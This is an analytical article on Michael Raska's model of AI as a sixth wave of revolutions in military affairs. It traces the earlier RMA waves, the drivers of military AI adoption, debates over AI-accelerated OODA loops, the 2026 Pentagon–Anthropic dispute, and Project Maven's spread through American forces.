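# Raska's sixth-wave model of artificial intelligence as a revolution in military affairs

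## Revolutions in military affairs and the five waves before AI

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a large change in how armed forces fight that occurs when they combine new technology with new operating concepts and organisation. The term spread through American defence circles in the 1990s, when many officers and officials expected computers, sensors and precision weapons to bring such a change. Michael Raska, who studies military innovation at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, argues that thinking about this revolution has passed through five "waves" since the early 1980s, and that artificial intelligence (AI) began a sixth in the mid-2010s.

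Raska (2020) set out the argument in *The Sixth RMA Wave*, which RSIS listed on 25 November 2020. The article opened a collection on new military technology in the August 2021 issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* (pp. 456–479). Raska, Zysk and Bowers (2022) reprinted the collection as a book, *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution*. Raska expects the AI wave to differ from the five earlier ones because the United States now faces a peer rival in China, commercial firms develop much of the technology, and machines may take over parts of the human role in combat.

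### What makes a change in warfare a revolution

In *Thinking about revolutions in warfare*, Murray and Knox (2001) trace the idea of a revolution in military affairs to historians of early modern Europe and to Soviet military theorists writing about their own future. The historians' debate began in 1955, when Michael Roberts argued in a lecture that Sweden under Gustavus Adolphus had started a "military revolution" in the early seventeenth century.

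Andrew Krepinevich, an American army officer, drew on both. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002) is an assessment he wrote in 1992 for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small office that studies long-term military competition. He argued that a revolution needs four elements. The first is technological change, such as better engines or computers, and the second is building that technology into military systems. The third is operational innovation, which means working out how to fight with those systems. The fourth is organisational adaptation, which means rearranging units and commands to suit the new way of fighting. Between the world wars several countries had engines, radios and improved aircraft, but on land Germany combined them far better than France did, which helped it defeat France in 1940.

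Krepinevich also set a standard for the size of the change, expecting the revolution he saw coming to raise military capabilities by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). He set no standard for speed, so a revolution by his definition can look gradual to the people living through it. The change from the trenches of the First World War to the mobile warfare of the Second took a generation, and nuclear weapons and doctrine took 10 to 15 years to emerge.

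Other definitions are looser or stricter. The British-American strategist Colin Gray, in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), defines an RMA simply as a radical change in the character or conduct of war, arguing that every added detail invites another objection. He found a test by Richard Hundley of the RAND research institute too restrictive. Under that test, an RMA must make a core ability of a dominant military power obsolete, create a new core ability, or do both. The historian Jeremy Black doubted that anyone had agreed criteria for telling a revolution from ordinary change, and nobody has really answered him. Even Krepinevich's tenfold gain is hard to check before a war, since it concerns combat "potential" as well as results.

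Knox and Murray, in *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050*, distinguish RMAs from "military revolutions", which are larger upheavals driven by vast social and political changes. Military institutions direct RMAs, for example by building armoured divisions, though usually with difficulty and ambiguous results. Nobody directs a military revolution. Gray summarises their list of military revolutions as the modern state of the seventeenth century, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and nuclear weapons.

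Gray thought the information revolution might belong on the same list. If it does, armed forces must respond to it, though they can still choose a poor response.

### From Soviet theory to American enthusiasm

Raska took his sequence from Gray. In the article's introduction, reprinted in *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution*, he says that Gray "briefly mentioned" five stages in another 2006 book. Raska added dates and a history for each stage.

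The first wave was Soviet. Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, notes that Soviet theorists had been discussing a third twentieth-century revolution since the mid-1970s, the first two being mechanised warfare and nuclear weapons. By the early 1980s they called it the military-technical revolution. Its best-known advocate, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, argued that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in their effect.

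The theory centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which satellites, aircraft and other sensors find targets, a command network combines the data and assigns the targets, and long-range precision weapons hit them before they move. According to Krepinevich, the Soviet writers expected whole countries to become the battlefield, with no line between front and rear. Warning time would shrink so far that a defender might have to strike first, and conventional weapons alone might decide a war between great powers. A second stage would bring lasers, particle beams and robotics.

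The Soviet Union had the theory but trailed in the technology. The theorists were reacting to American projects such as Assault Breaker, a 1970s scheme for rockets that would scatter guided bomblets over Soviet armour far behind the front. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, recalled in his foreword to Krepinevich's assessment that his office noticed the Soviet anxiety and decided it would be useful to increase it by investing more in these systems. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could build the kind of force Ogarkov wanted. Krepinevich thought the reconnaissance-strike complex may have first appeared on the American side in the 1991 Gulf War.

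That war greatly strengthened the second wave, the American adaptation of the early 1990s. Marshall had begun discussing the subject with Krepinevich in late 1990, and in August 1991 he asked for a full study of whether the Soviet theorists were right. The study, which circulated in July 1992, concluded that they probably were. According to the study, a force that could collect and move information faster than its enemy and strike precisely at long range could attack all of an opponent's vital targets at once, instead of first wearing down the opposing army.

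Krepinevich thought the revolution was still at an early stage. He compared the Gulf War to Cambrai, the 1917 battle that gave a glimpse of what massed tanks could do, and put the United States of 1992 roughly where armies had stood in the early 1920s. American forces needed nearly six months to connect their systems, and even then realised only a fraction of the potential. They struggled to find mobile Scud missiles and to judge what their bombs had destroyed. Iraq also neglected simple countermeasures that a later enemy would use.

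The second wave produced mostly analysis, although Marshall wanted experimental units, new career paths for innovative officers and a procurement system that could buy equipment in small numbers for trials. Cooper's *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs* counts at least three summer studies and many conferences and war games. Participants agreed that an RMA involved more than technology, but disagreed on priorities. Krepinevich complained that few people had written down how to fight with the new systems. His office changed the name from "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs" because readers kept assuming the revolution was about technology.

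In the third wave, from the middle to the end of the 1990s, the idea spread beyond Marshall's circle and, by Gray's account, technological enthusiasts took it over. The most prominent was Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1996. Owens proposed a "system of systems" that would connect surveillance, command networks and precision weapons across the services, so that commanders could see nearly everything of importance in a large area and strike it. Enthusiasts spoke of dispersing the "fog of war", the uncertainty commanders have always faced. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski did much to popularise network-centric warfare, which applied similar reasoning to whole forces. The reasoning was that units sharing one picture of the battle can act faster together than better-armed units that do not.

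The Joint Chiefs put much of this into *Joint Vision 2010*, their 1996 statement of how the services should develop. In RSIS's *4IR* (2021), Richard Bitzinger, a frequent co-author of Raska's, lists the programme's promises as information dominance, networked forces and long-range precision strike. He judges that it overpromised and underdelivered, and that armed forces evolved cautiously.

The RMA also appealed to governments for financial reasons, because they were cutting forces after the Cold War and liked the idea of getting more capability from fewer resources. According to Wirtz, in Military Strategy Magazine, the RMA never produced a smaller and cheaper military; the cuts came anyway and made the RMA more attractive. Wirtz also notes that the planners had high-intensity conventional fighting in mind when many observers expected insurgencies and other small wars.

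### Transformation and the loss of faith

In the fourth wave, Donald Rumsfeld, American defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, made the idea official policy under the name "defense transformation" and put Cebrowski in charge of a new office for it. The programme promised more than in the 1990s, adding new ways of planning, buying and fighting to better networks. The army began breaking up its large divisions into brigades that it could send abroad separately. The services also experimented with "effects-based operations", which meant choosing targets by predicting how an enemy's whole political and military system would react to losing them.

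Early warnings came from the programme's own exercises. In Millennium Challenge, a very large war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and used small boats, missiles and motorcycle messengers to sink much of the American fleet. The organisers restored the ships and restricted his options. Six years later General James Mattis, then head of the command that had run the exercise, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations because the method relied on enemy reactions being far more predictable than they are. Bitzinger describes the fourth wave as "limited implementation" in *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, published in Insight Turkey.

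By then the fifth wave, one of criticism, was well under way. Raska dates it from 2005 and ties it to Iraq and Afghanistan in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a restatement of his argument for a Japanese defence symposium in December 2021. American forces had beaten the Iraqi army in weeks and then faced an insurgency that sensors and precision weapons did little to end. Israel had adopted some of the same thinking, and in Lebanon in 2006 a month of air strikes and ground fighting failed to stop Hezbollah's rockets.

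In Raska's account, critics concluded that "transformation" had come to justify virtually every defence proposal, which suggested that nobody had a strategy. They also concluded that its supporters had tried to solve strategic problems with technology while forgetting that enemies adapt. Gray made the second point at length in February 2006, arguing that war is a duel and that every revolutionary change sets off a search for antidotes, which eventually succeeds.

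Gray, himself one of the critics, admitted that they had come close to writing as if equipment hardly mattered, after showing that organisation, ideas and morale usually matter more. He observed that high morale does not last long against a better-armed enemy at close quarters.

The dates of the waves are approximate, and some waves overlap. Scepticism about the RMA began before the Iraq war. *Beware the RMAnia*, a Brookings paper from the 1990s, described some of the most ambitious RMA concepts as "nebulous and exaggerated", though it added that nobody should dismiss the case for rapid transformation out of hand. The Pentagon was still pursuing transformation when Gray wrote in 2006, a year into what Raska counts as the reversal.

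### How much the earlier waves changed

Raska finds that none of the five waves fully achieved what its supporters intended, because their ambitions exceeded the technology, budgets and operational capabilities of the time. In the 2021 restatement, he adds that change was mostly incremental. Some ideas, such as network-centric warfare, matured, but armed forces mainly fitted digital technology into the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already had.

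The finding best fits the third and fourth waves, whose programmes fell short in the ways Raska describes. It fits the first two awkwardly because they were mainly theory. It hardly applies to the fifth, in which writers promised only a more sober discussion and arguably achieved it.

It also judges the waves by what their proponents envisioned, which is a hard test for any reform to pass. Warfare could have changed greatly and still fallen short of Owens's hopes. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, counts the 1991 Gulf War as an RMA because the American-led coalition took apart a supposedly sophisticated air-defence system within hours and destroyed an armoured force in about a hundred hours. And if Krepinevich was right that the size of the change matters and not its pace, thirty years of small steps could add up to a revolution. Raska's evidence shows that reformers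 repeatedly expected too much too soon, but it leaves open whether information technology revolutionised war.

### What "sixth" means

The word "wave" can mean two things here, and how to read the whole model depends on which is meant. In the article's introduction, Raska describes the waves as stages in theoretical and policy debates, and says that all five were subsets of a single information-technology RMA (IT-RMA). On that reading, there has been at most one revolution, debated in five different ways. AI then opens the sixth phase of the debate, and if it does produce a revolution, that will be the second in Raska's account.

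Bitzinger instead treats each wave as a revolution. His Insight Turkey commentary introduces Raska's list as five waves of military innovation, "that is, Revolutions in Military Affairs", and his RSIS commentary contrasts AI with "previous RMAs". Doicariu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise explores whether a sixth RMA is taking shape. But the five waves cannot all be revolutions, because the second was largely an American study of the first and the fifth consisted of doubts about the RMA idea.

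Anyone who wants a sixth revolution needs a different list of five, and the other lists put AI in different places.

| Whose count | What comes before AI | Where AI would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Raska's introduction | Five phases of debate about one IT-RMA | Sixth phase, possibly the second revolution |
| Insight Turkey | Five RMAs, one of them a period of doubt | Sixth revolution |
| Krepinevich | Four revolutions since Napoleon, then the information-based one | Sixth revolution, if AI counts separately from other computing |
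| Gray, extending Knox and Murray | Five military revolutions, then the information revolution | Part of the sixth, or a seventh |
| Murray in 2021 | Four "military-social revolutions", then one in science, information technology and communications | Probably part of the fifth, which is still going on |

AI is also sixth in Krepinevich's count, but only by coincidence, because his first four revolutions, which include railways and nuclear weapons, are unrelated to Raska's waves.

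The two readings also need different evidence. A sixth phase of debate has begun if strategists and defence ministries have turned their attention and some of their money to AI, and they plainly have. A sixth revolution would have to meet something like Krepinevich's standard, with new concepts and organisations as well as new machines, and a very large gain in what armed forces can do. Raska blurs the difference by calling the new phase both a "wave" and an "AI-RMA". He is less concerned with whether AI is "the one" that finally breaks with past warfare than with whether a Chinese AI-RMA could cancel out the American one.

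## Three drivers that set the AI wave apart

Raska's case for a sixth wave rests mainly on how military AI spreads. In his 2021 restatement, he argues that it is spreading much faster than earlier information technology did. He attributes this to three "drivers" that he thinks reinforce one another: great-power rivalry, commercial development and the changing human role in combat. Rivalry makes armed forces want AI, the commercial market supplies it, and armed forces hand more of the work to machines because they want to act before an enemy does.

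### A rival with its own AI programme

From the Soviet collapse until recently, no country could match American military technology, and the United States stayed far ahead even when Rumsfeld's transformation fell short of its promises. Raska argues that the United States no longer has this margin for failure, because China can now pursue an AI-RMA of its own, as can Russia to a lesser degree. As the American lead shrinks, each new technology matters more to both sides, and both adopt it faster for fear of falling behind.

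This is why Raska prefers to ask whether a Chinese or Russian AI-RMA could "nullify" the American one, or at least weaken it. If both sides field similar systems, warfare could change enormously without either gaining an edge. Even a tenfold gain in capability, Krepinevich's standard for a revolution, would then give the United States little advantage over China, though it would still give it a large one over a country without such systems.

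Raska traces great-power rivalry back to Athens and Sparta, but he argues that the present contest is more complicated because the United States and China depend on each other economically while competing. He adds that the United States has not faced a peer for decades. This distinguishes the AI wave from the four earlier waves that took shape in the United States, but less clearly from the first, when Soviet theorists were reacting to a rival's weapons programmes in much the way Raska describes.

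The word "peer" is also open to doubt. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which researchers count in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. According to *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the Chinese company Huawei has about 81,000 H100-equivalents at its data centre in Inner Mongolia and may have 141,000 there in early 2028. The website *US vs China* cites Epoch data from March 2025 showing 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, in a sample that covers only 10–20% of the world's total.

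China will struggle to close the gap with chips of its own. The main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total output of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly finds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

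However, the size of the gap depends partly on American export policy, because China can buy chips that it cannot make. CFR estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers also do well with the chips they have. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

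Computing power is also an imperfect measure of military strength. A small model that recognises vehicles can run on a chip inside a drone, while a planning staff that wants thousands of AI agents working at once needs a data centre. A country can also nullify an advantage without copying it. China could jam the links between American sensors and weapons, or feed them false data, with far less computing power than the United States uses to run them. This fits Gray's point about antidotes, which supports Raska's argument more than a comparison of chip numbers weakens it.

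This driver also works through fear of rivals, whether or not they have reached parity. Insight Turkey quotes the American government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 described China as having the "might, talent, and ambition" to challenge American military superiority. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (January 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thought the department had used too little AI and wanted it adopted quickly throughout the workforce. Annett and Giordano, who work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, add that rivals' plans for AI-enabled warfare push American forces to hurry, leaving less patience for evaluation and debate.

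So rivalry explains the pace of adoption fairly well. Whether China could cancel an American lead is much less certain, because its models are close to American ones in quality but it has far less capacity to run them at scale.

### Technology from civilian firms

Raska's second driver is that most work on AI takes place in companies with civilian customers. Insight Turkey gives a figure from 2006 that puts commercial research spending worldwide at about ten times military research spending. Armed forces adapt this civilian technology for their own use, a process defence analysts call "spin-on". A company that sells to everyone cannot easily keep its technology for one army, so smaller countries gain access too, and the large arms manufacturers are no longer the only source of new military technology.

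Earlier waves also used civilian electronics. Bitzinger's example of spin-on is the microelectronics industry that emerged in the 1960s, whose circuits, processors and software later went into weapons. Raska admits that the older waves used some dual-use technology, but argues that the scale has changed. That is probably right, but a change in scale distinguishes the AI wave less than a change in kind would.

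Bitzinger describes "military-civil fusion", which is closer to a difference in kind because civilian and military researchers work together from the earliest stage and draw on a common stock of technology. American practice in 2026 still looks a lot like ordinary spin-on. According to Annett and Giordano, the Pentagon plans to put commercial language models on its classified and unclassified networks. The models include Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company first released to the public.

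Chatham House (2026) describes a surge of investment in defence and dual-use technology, driven partly by governments that no longer want to depend on foreign suppliers for AI. It expects a more fragmented industry that neither the United States nor China can easily dominate, with some countries accepting systems below the cutting edge in return for control over them. If so, the second driver may weaken itself, because governments worried about relying on a global market will pay for national alternatives, and some innovation will again begin with defence.

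They have reason to worry about control, as the Pentagon found in 2026 with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

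Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

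Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the Pentagon and President Trump. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

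A firm that builds missiles to a government's order does not usually decide which wars they are used in. Anthropic could turn down terms it disliked because its product had many other buyers, as one would expect from Raska's second driver. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic agree, but it could exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, and it had other suppliers. Commercial origin gives a company a veto over its own product, but not over military AI as a whole as long as several companies make comparable models.

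### Machines in the decision loop

One of Anthropic's two prohibitions concerned autonomous weapons, which are part of Raska's third driver. In 2021 Raska argued that algorithms might shape commanders' decisions and that lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, might take over some of the fighting. He has since developed the idea using the OODA loop, a model of decision-making from air combat.

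John Boyd, an American air force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea, devised the loop in the 1970s. A pilot observes the situation, orients himself by working out what it means, decides what to do, acts, and then observes again. A pilot who completes this cycle faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation before the opponent can respond. Boyd later extended the model to whole wars. He considered orientation the most important step, because that is when people use their training, culture and experience to make sense of what they observe. He wanted to confuse the enemy's orientation as well as act faster.

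*Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (Raska, January 2025) argues that AI could run much of the loop faster than any person. Modern sensors produce more data than a staff can read. Software sorts the data and recommends actions, which saves time but leaves human approval as the slowest step. There may be no time for approval against a hypersonic missile, so people would set rules beforehand for the machine to apply. Raska expects such "Super-OODA loops" to develop over about two decades. The table condenses the stages from *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025), a policy note published three months after the first paper.

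| Step | Human-driven loop | Loop with current technology | Raska's "Super-OODA loop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Eyesight and basic sensors | Live data from satellites, drones and radar | Sensors and software that anticipate enemy moves |
| Orient | Training and experience | AI combines the data and finds patterns | Software keeps revising its model of the enemy |
| Decide | A person chooses | Software advises, with some automation in urgent cases | Machines choose, with limited human oversight |
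| Act | A person carries it out | Partly automated systems, such as missile defence | Machines direct other machines under preset rules |

American forces have already shortened the approval step. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* reports that operators in Scarlet Dragon, a 2025 army exercise, approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. The defence company Anduril is aiming for about 90 seconds between detecting a target and striking it. Both figures belong in the table's middle column, which covers current technology, because people still approved the strikes in the exercise. The figures measure only speed, and people who approve strikes quickly may review them less carefully.

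Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, think that AI will make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they treat machine learning as a technology that makes it cheaper to predict, or infer something unknown from data. A decision also requires data, judgment about which outcomes matter, and action. When one of these ingredients becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the others become more valuable. Their shorter version in The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, uses the example of rain. An AI can predict a shower, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

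Companies such as Amazon and FedEx have done well with AI because they collect a lot of good data and choose carefully what to predict. Both are harder in war, where enemies hide and lie, past battles may be a poor guide to the next one, and governments often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI-enabled conflict to bring uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they called human judgment both an organisational strength and a strategic liability, since an army that depends on it gives its enemies something to attack.

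The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Raska's forecast is most convincing for tasks like missile defence, where everyone agrees on the goal and the data are mostly physical measurements, so people can make the necessary judgements in advance and write them into the rules. In a counterinsurgency or a crisis between nuclear powers, the goal may be in dispute, and there Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is most convincing.

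The two accounts differ on who frames the choice. Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme fits best when the machine predicts and a person then judges, but Annett and Giordano describe systems that select which data matter and which options reach the commander. An officer who picks the best of three options has used judgment, but the software has already discarded a fourth, perhaps for reasons nobody examined. Judgment may therefore be as valuable as Goldfarb and Lindsay say and still pass to machines by default.

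Other critics doubt that speed is the right goal. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power studies, argues that acting at the moment of greatest advantage may help more than acting first. It also questions whether a model of one pilot fighting another still works for large organisations, where many interdependent loops run at different speeds. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, warns that forces, in their rush for speed, are reducing Boyd's four steps to two, "predict" and "act", which would cut out orientation, the step Boyd cared about most.

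RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), by Dennis Phua, applies the problem to crises. Software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but working out what the other side intends takes longer, and leaders may feel they must act in the meantime. If they raise readiness as a precaution, the other side may read it as preparation for an attack and respond in kind. In 1983 Soviet warning systems wrongly indicated incoming missiles, but the Soviet Union did not retaliate. Phua uses this case to argue that time to reconsider can matter a great deal and that faster systems may leave less of it, though he does not claim that AI would have changed the outcome.

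Raska shares many of these worries. In 2021 he called trust the critical question, especially where a failure could be disastrous, and cited the engineer Missy Cummings on the many systems that were billed as ready for operational use and then failed expensively. He also warned about adversarial machine learning, which is feeding an AI system false data to make it reach wrong conclusions, and suggested that it might disrupt international security more than AI itself. He pointed out that many armed forces still struggle to connect the systems of their own army, navy and air force. A Super-OODA loop would need all of those connections to work in real time, even under attack.

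In his April 2025 note, Raska writes of a "digital fog of war", in which events reach commanders through several AI systems of uneven reliability and nobody can check the reasoning in time. More data could then reduce clarity, and an enemy who corrupted the orientation step could turn the loop's speed against its owner. He describes the Super-OODA loop as still "largely academic and theoretical", which is much more cautious than his January commentary, where he credited such loops with "unparalleled speed and precision".

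The same note also changes the list of drivers. It keeps competition and dual-use technology, but the third driver is now the convergence of AI with other fields, such as quantum sensing and synthetic biology. AI-assisted decision-making is listed instead among the features of the resulting AI-RMA. This arrangement is more logical because rivalry and commercial supply help explain why armed forces adopt AI, while a change in the human role is mostly a result of adoption. That change drives adoption only when one side automates because it fears that the other will be faster, which is a form of competition.

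### How strong the claim is

Writing in Insight Turkey in 2022, Bitzinger presented Raska's conclusion without qualification. Quoting page 474 of Raska's article, he wrote that the AI-RMA "signifies a real disruptive shift in warfare", with new technology, doctrine and organisation. Raska is more guarded in his own restatement, where he leaves open whether emerging technologies "really signify a 'disruptive' shift in warfare" or a merely evolutionary change.

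The two phrases are so alike that they may share an origin. Bitzinger quotes only part of a sentence, and the part he left out may have included a "whether" or an "if". The article's title ends in a question mark, and its abstract refers only to "significant military changes". Bitzinger was more careful in his February 2021 RSIS commentary, where he wrote that if Raska was right, "we might be finally getting the RMA we have been looking for". But Raska does sometimes make the bolder claim. In RSIS's *The Future of Digital Warfare* (2022), he writes that the AI wave "will fundamentally differ" from the earlier ones, in which cyber capabilities assisted the use of force without changing it.

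The cautious reading fits Raska's argument better, because the drivers are not enough to support the bold one. They give reasons to expect armed forces to adopt AI quickly and widely, but a technology can spread quickly and still change little about who wins. Tanks and aircraft, which Krepinevich uses as examples, spread slowly over a generation and changed a great deal. Bitzinger, despite his enthusiasm, thought the effects of AI on military balances would probably take decades to appear.

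## How military AI spreads between countries

Rivalry and a commercial market may push every large armed force towards AI, but some will get much further than others. *The Sixth RMA Wave* cites an earlier paper by Raska, *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (Raska, 2020), that offers a way to compare them. Raska observes there that powerful new technologies rarely spread evenly. Even armed forces with access to the same technology differ in how well they can pay for it, reorganise around it and work out how to fight with it.

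### Three axes and three tiers

Raska's framework has three axes with three steps each. The first axis, the conceptual path, describes where a new way of fighting comes from. In emulation, an armed force imitates another. In adaptation, it adjusts its existing means and methods, and many small adjustments may eventually produce something new. In innovation, it develops its own new technologies, tactics, strategies and structures.

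The technological pattern tracks how far an idea has got. Raska takes its steps from a 1999 article by the American strategist Thomas Mahnken on how to detect innovation in foreign armed forces. During speculation, people notice that a technology might solve a military problem. During experimentation, the services set up laboratories and trial units. Implementation begins when military leaders agree to adopt what worked. Outsiders can look for several signs of it:

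- new formations or experimental units made permanent
- revised doctrine
- money for the new concepts
- a formal strategy for the change
- new branches and career paths
- field exercises that use the new doctrine, units or equipment

The third axis is organisational change, which runs from exploration (first attempts in an unfamiliar field) through modernisation (steady upgrades to existing forces) to transformation (a disruptive break with them). This axis is not fully independent of the other two, because Raska includes speculation and emulation in his definition of exploration and uses the other axes to work out how large the organisational change is. Unlike Krepinevich, he thinks a disruptive innovation may not need breakthroughs in technology, doctrine and organisation all at once.

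How far a country can go in adopting military AI depends partly on its defence industry. Raska borrows three tiers from Keith Krause's 1992 study of the arms trade. Tier 1 countries are "critical innovators" at the frontier of defence production, Tier 2 countries adapt and modify advanced technology, and Tier 3 countries copy what already exists. These tiers suit jet engines better than AI, because if most AI comes from civilian companies, as Raska argues, a country with a modest arms industry and excellent software firms could be stronger than its tier suggests.

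The spread of military AI also depends on "adoption capacity", which Raska defines as the money and organisational capital needed to take up an innovation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed this idea in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Carrier warfare required a great deal of money and a new kind of navy, so few countries adopted it. An innovation that is cheap but upsets established habits can favour newcomers, who have fewer habits to give up.

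### Project Maven on the three axes

Raska applied the framework to whole countries, but it is easier to follow in a single programme. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI effort, has lasted long enough to go through most of the framework's steps.

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, created Project Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were filming more video than analysts could watch, so Work wanted software to find objects in it, starting with the campaign against Islamic State. He wanted results in 90-day sprints. The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and began with 38 classes of objects, according to an early Department of War account. A week into combat trials, the software was recognising people,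 vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

In Raska's model, this was adaptation because analysts kept the same job and got help with it. The technology moved from speculation to experimentation within a year, while the organisation was still at the exploration stage.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon took its place. The most important experiments then moved to the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop game in the headquarters basement and grew to three events a year, according to the Department of War. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers and engineers developed the Maven Smart System there in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise.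 The system gathers sensor data on one map, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests through the chain of command. When the weather changed and an algorithm became less accurate, soldiers noticed and the developers improved it.

The corps also turned Maven from a tool for intelligence analysts into one for directing artillery. This probably caused more trouble than an ordinary upgrade would have. It created friction with the intelligence community, which had planned to use the money differently, and some soldiers at first thought the technology was useless.

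Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. But this compares exercises with a war, and it counts the people in the cell without the engineers who supported them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the result the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it is the same result from the same exercises. Maven did less well in other tests, including one set in which it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps' human analysts.

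Maven then spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). He linked the growth to the war with Iran, which began on 28 February.

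Formal adoption took longer. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that the Pentagon divided Maven between two offices in 2022 and that an official blamed Congress for delays. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes how demanding that deadline was. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it.

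The signs of implementation are therefore mixed. The clearest is funding, with CSIS reporting a 2027 request of $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network. The exercises are regular, and Feinberg's memo made AI-enabled decisions the "cornerstone" of the strategy for connecting the services' sensors and weapons. The army also created a career field for AI officers in late 2025, though the field covers much more than Maven.

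There is less evidence of new doctrine or combat units. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. It encouraged each command to name someone to lead the work and said that an implementation plan would follow (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The marines had also replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application, a useful change but hardly a new way of fighting. The Coast Guard included Maven in its plans in November (Harper, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026).

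| Stage of Maven | Conceptual path | Technological pattern | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video, 2017–18 | Adaptation | Speculation, then experimentation | Exploration |
| Scarlet Dragon, 2020–24 | Adaptation, perhaps becoming innovation | Experimentation | Modernisation of one corps' targeting |
| Wide use, 2024–26 | Innovation, if doctrine and structures follow | Implementation, still incomplete | Modernisation; transformation unproven |

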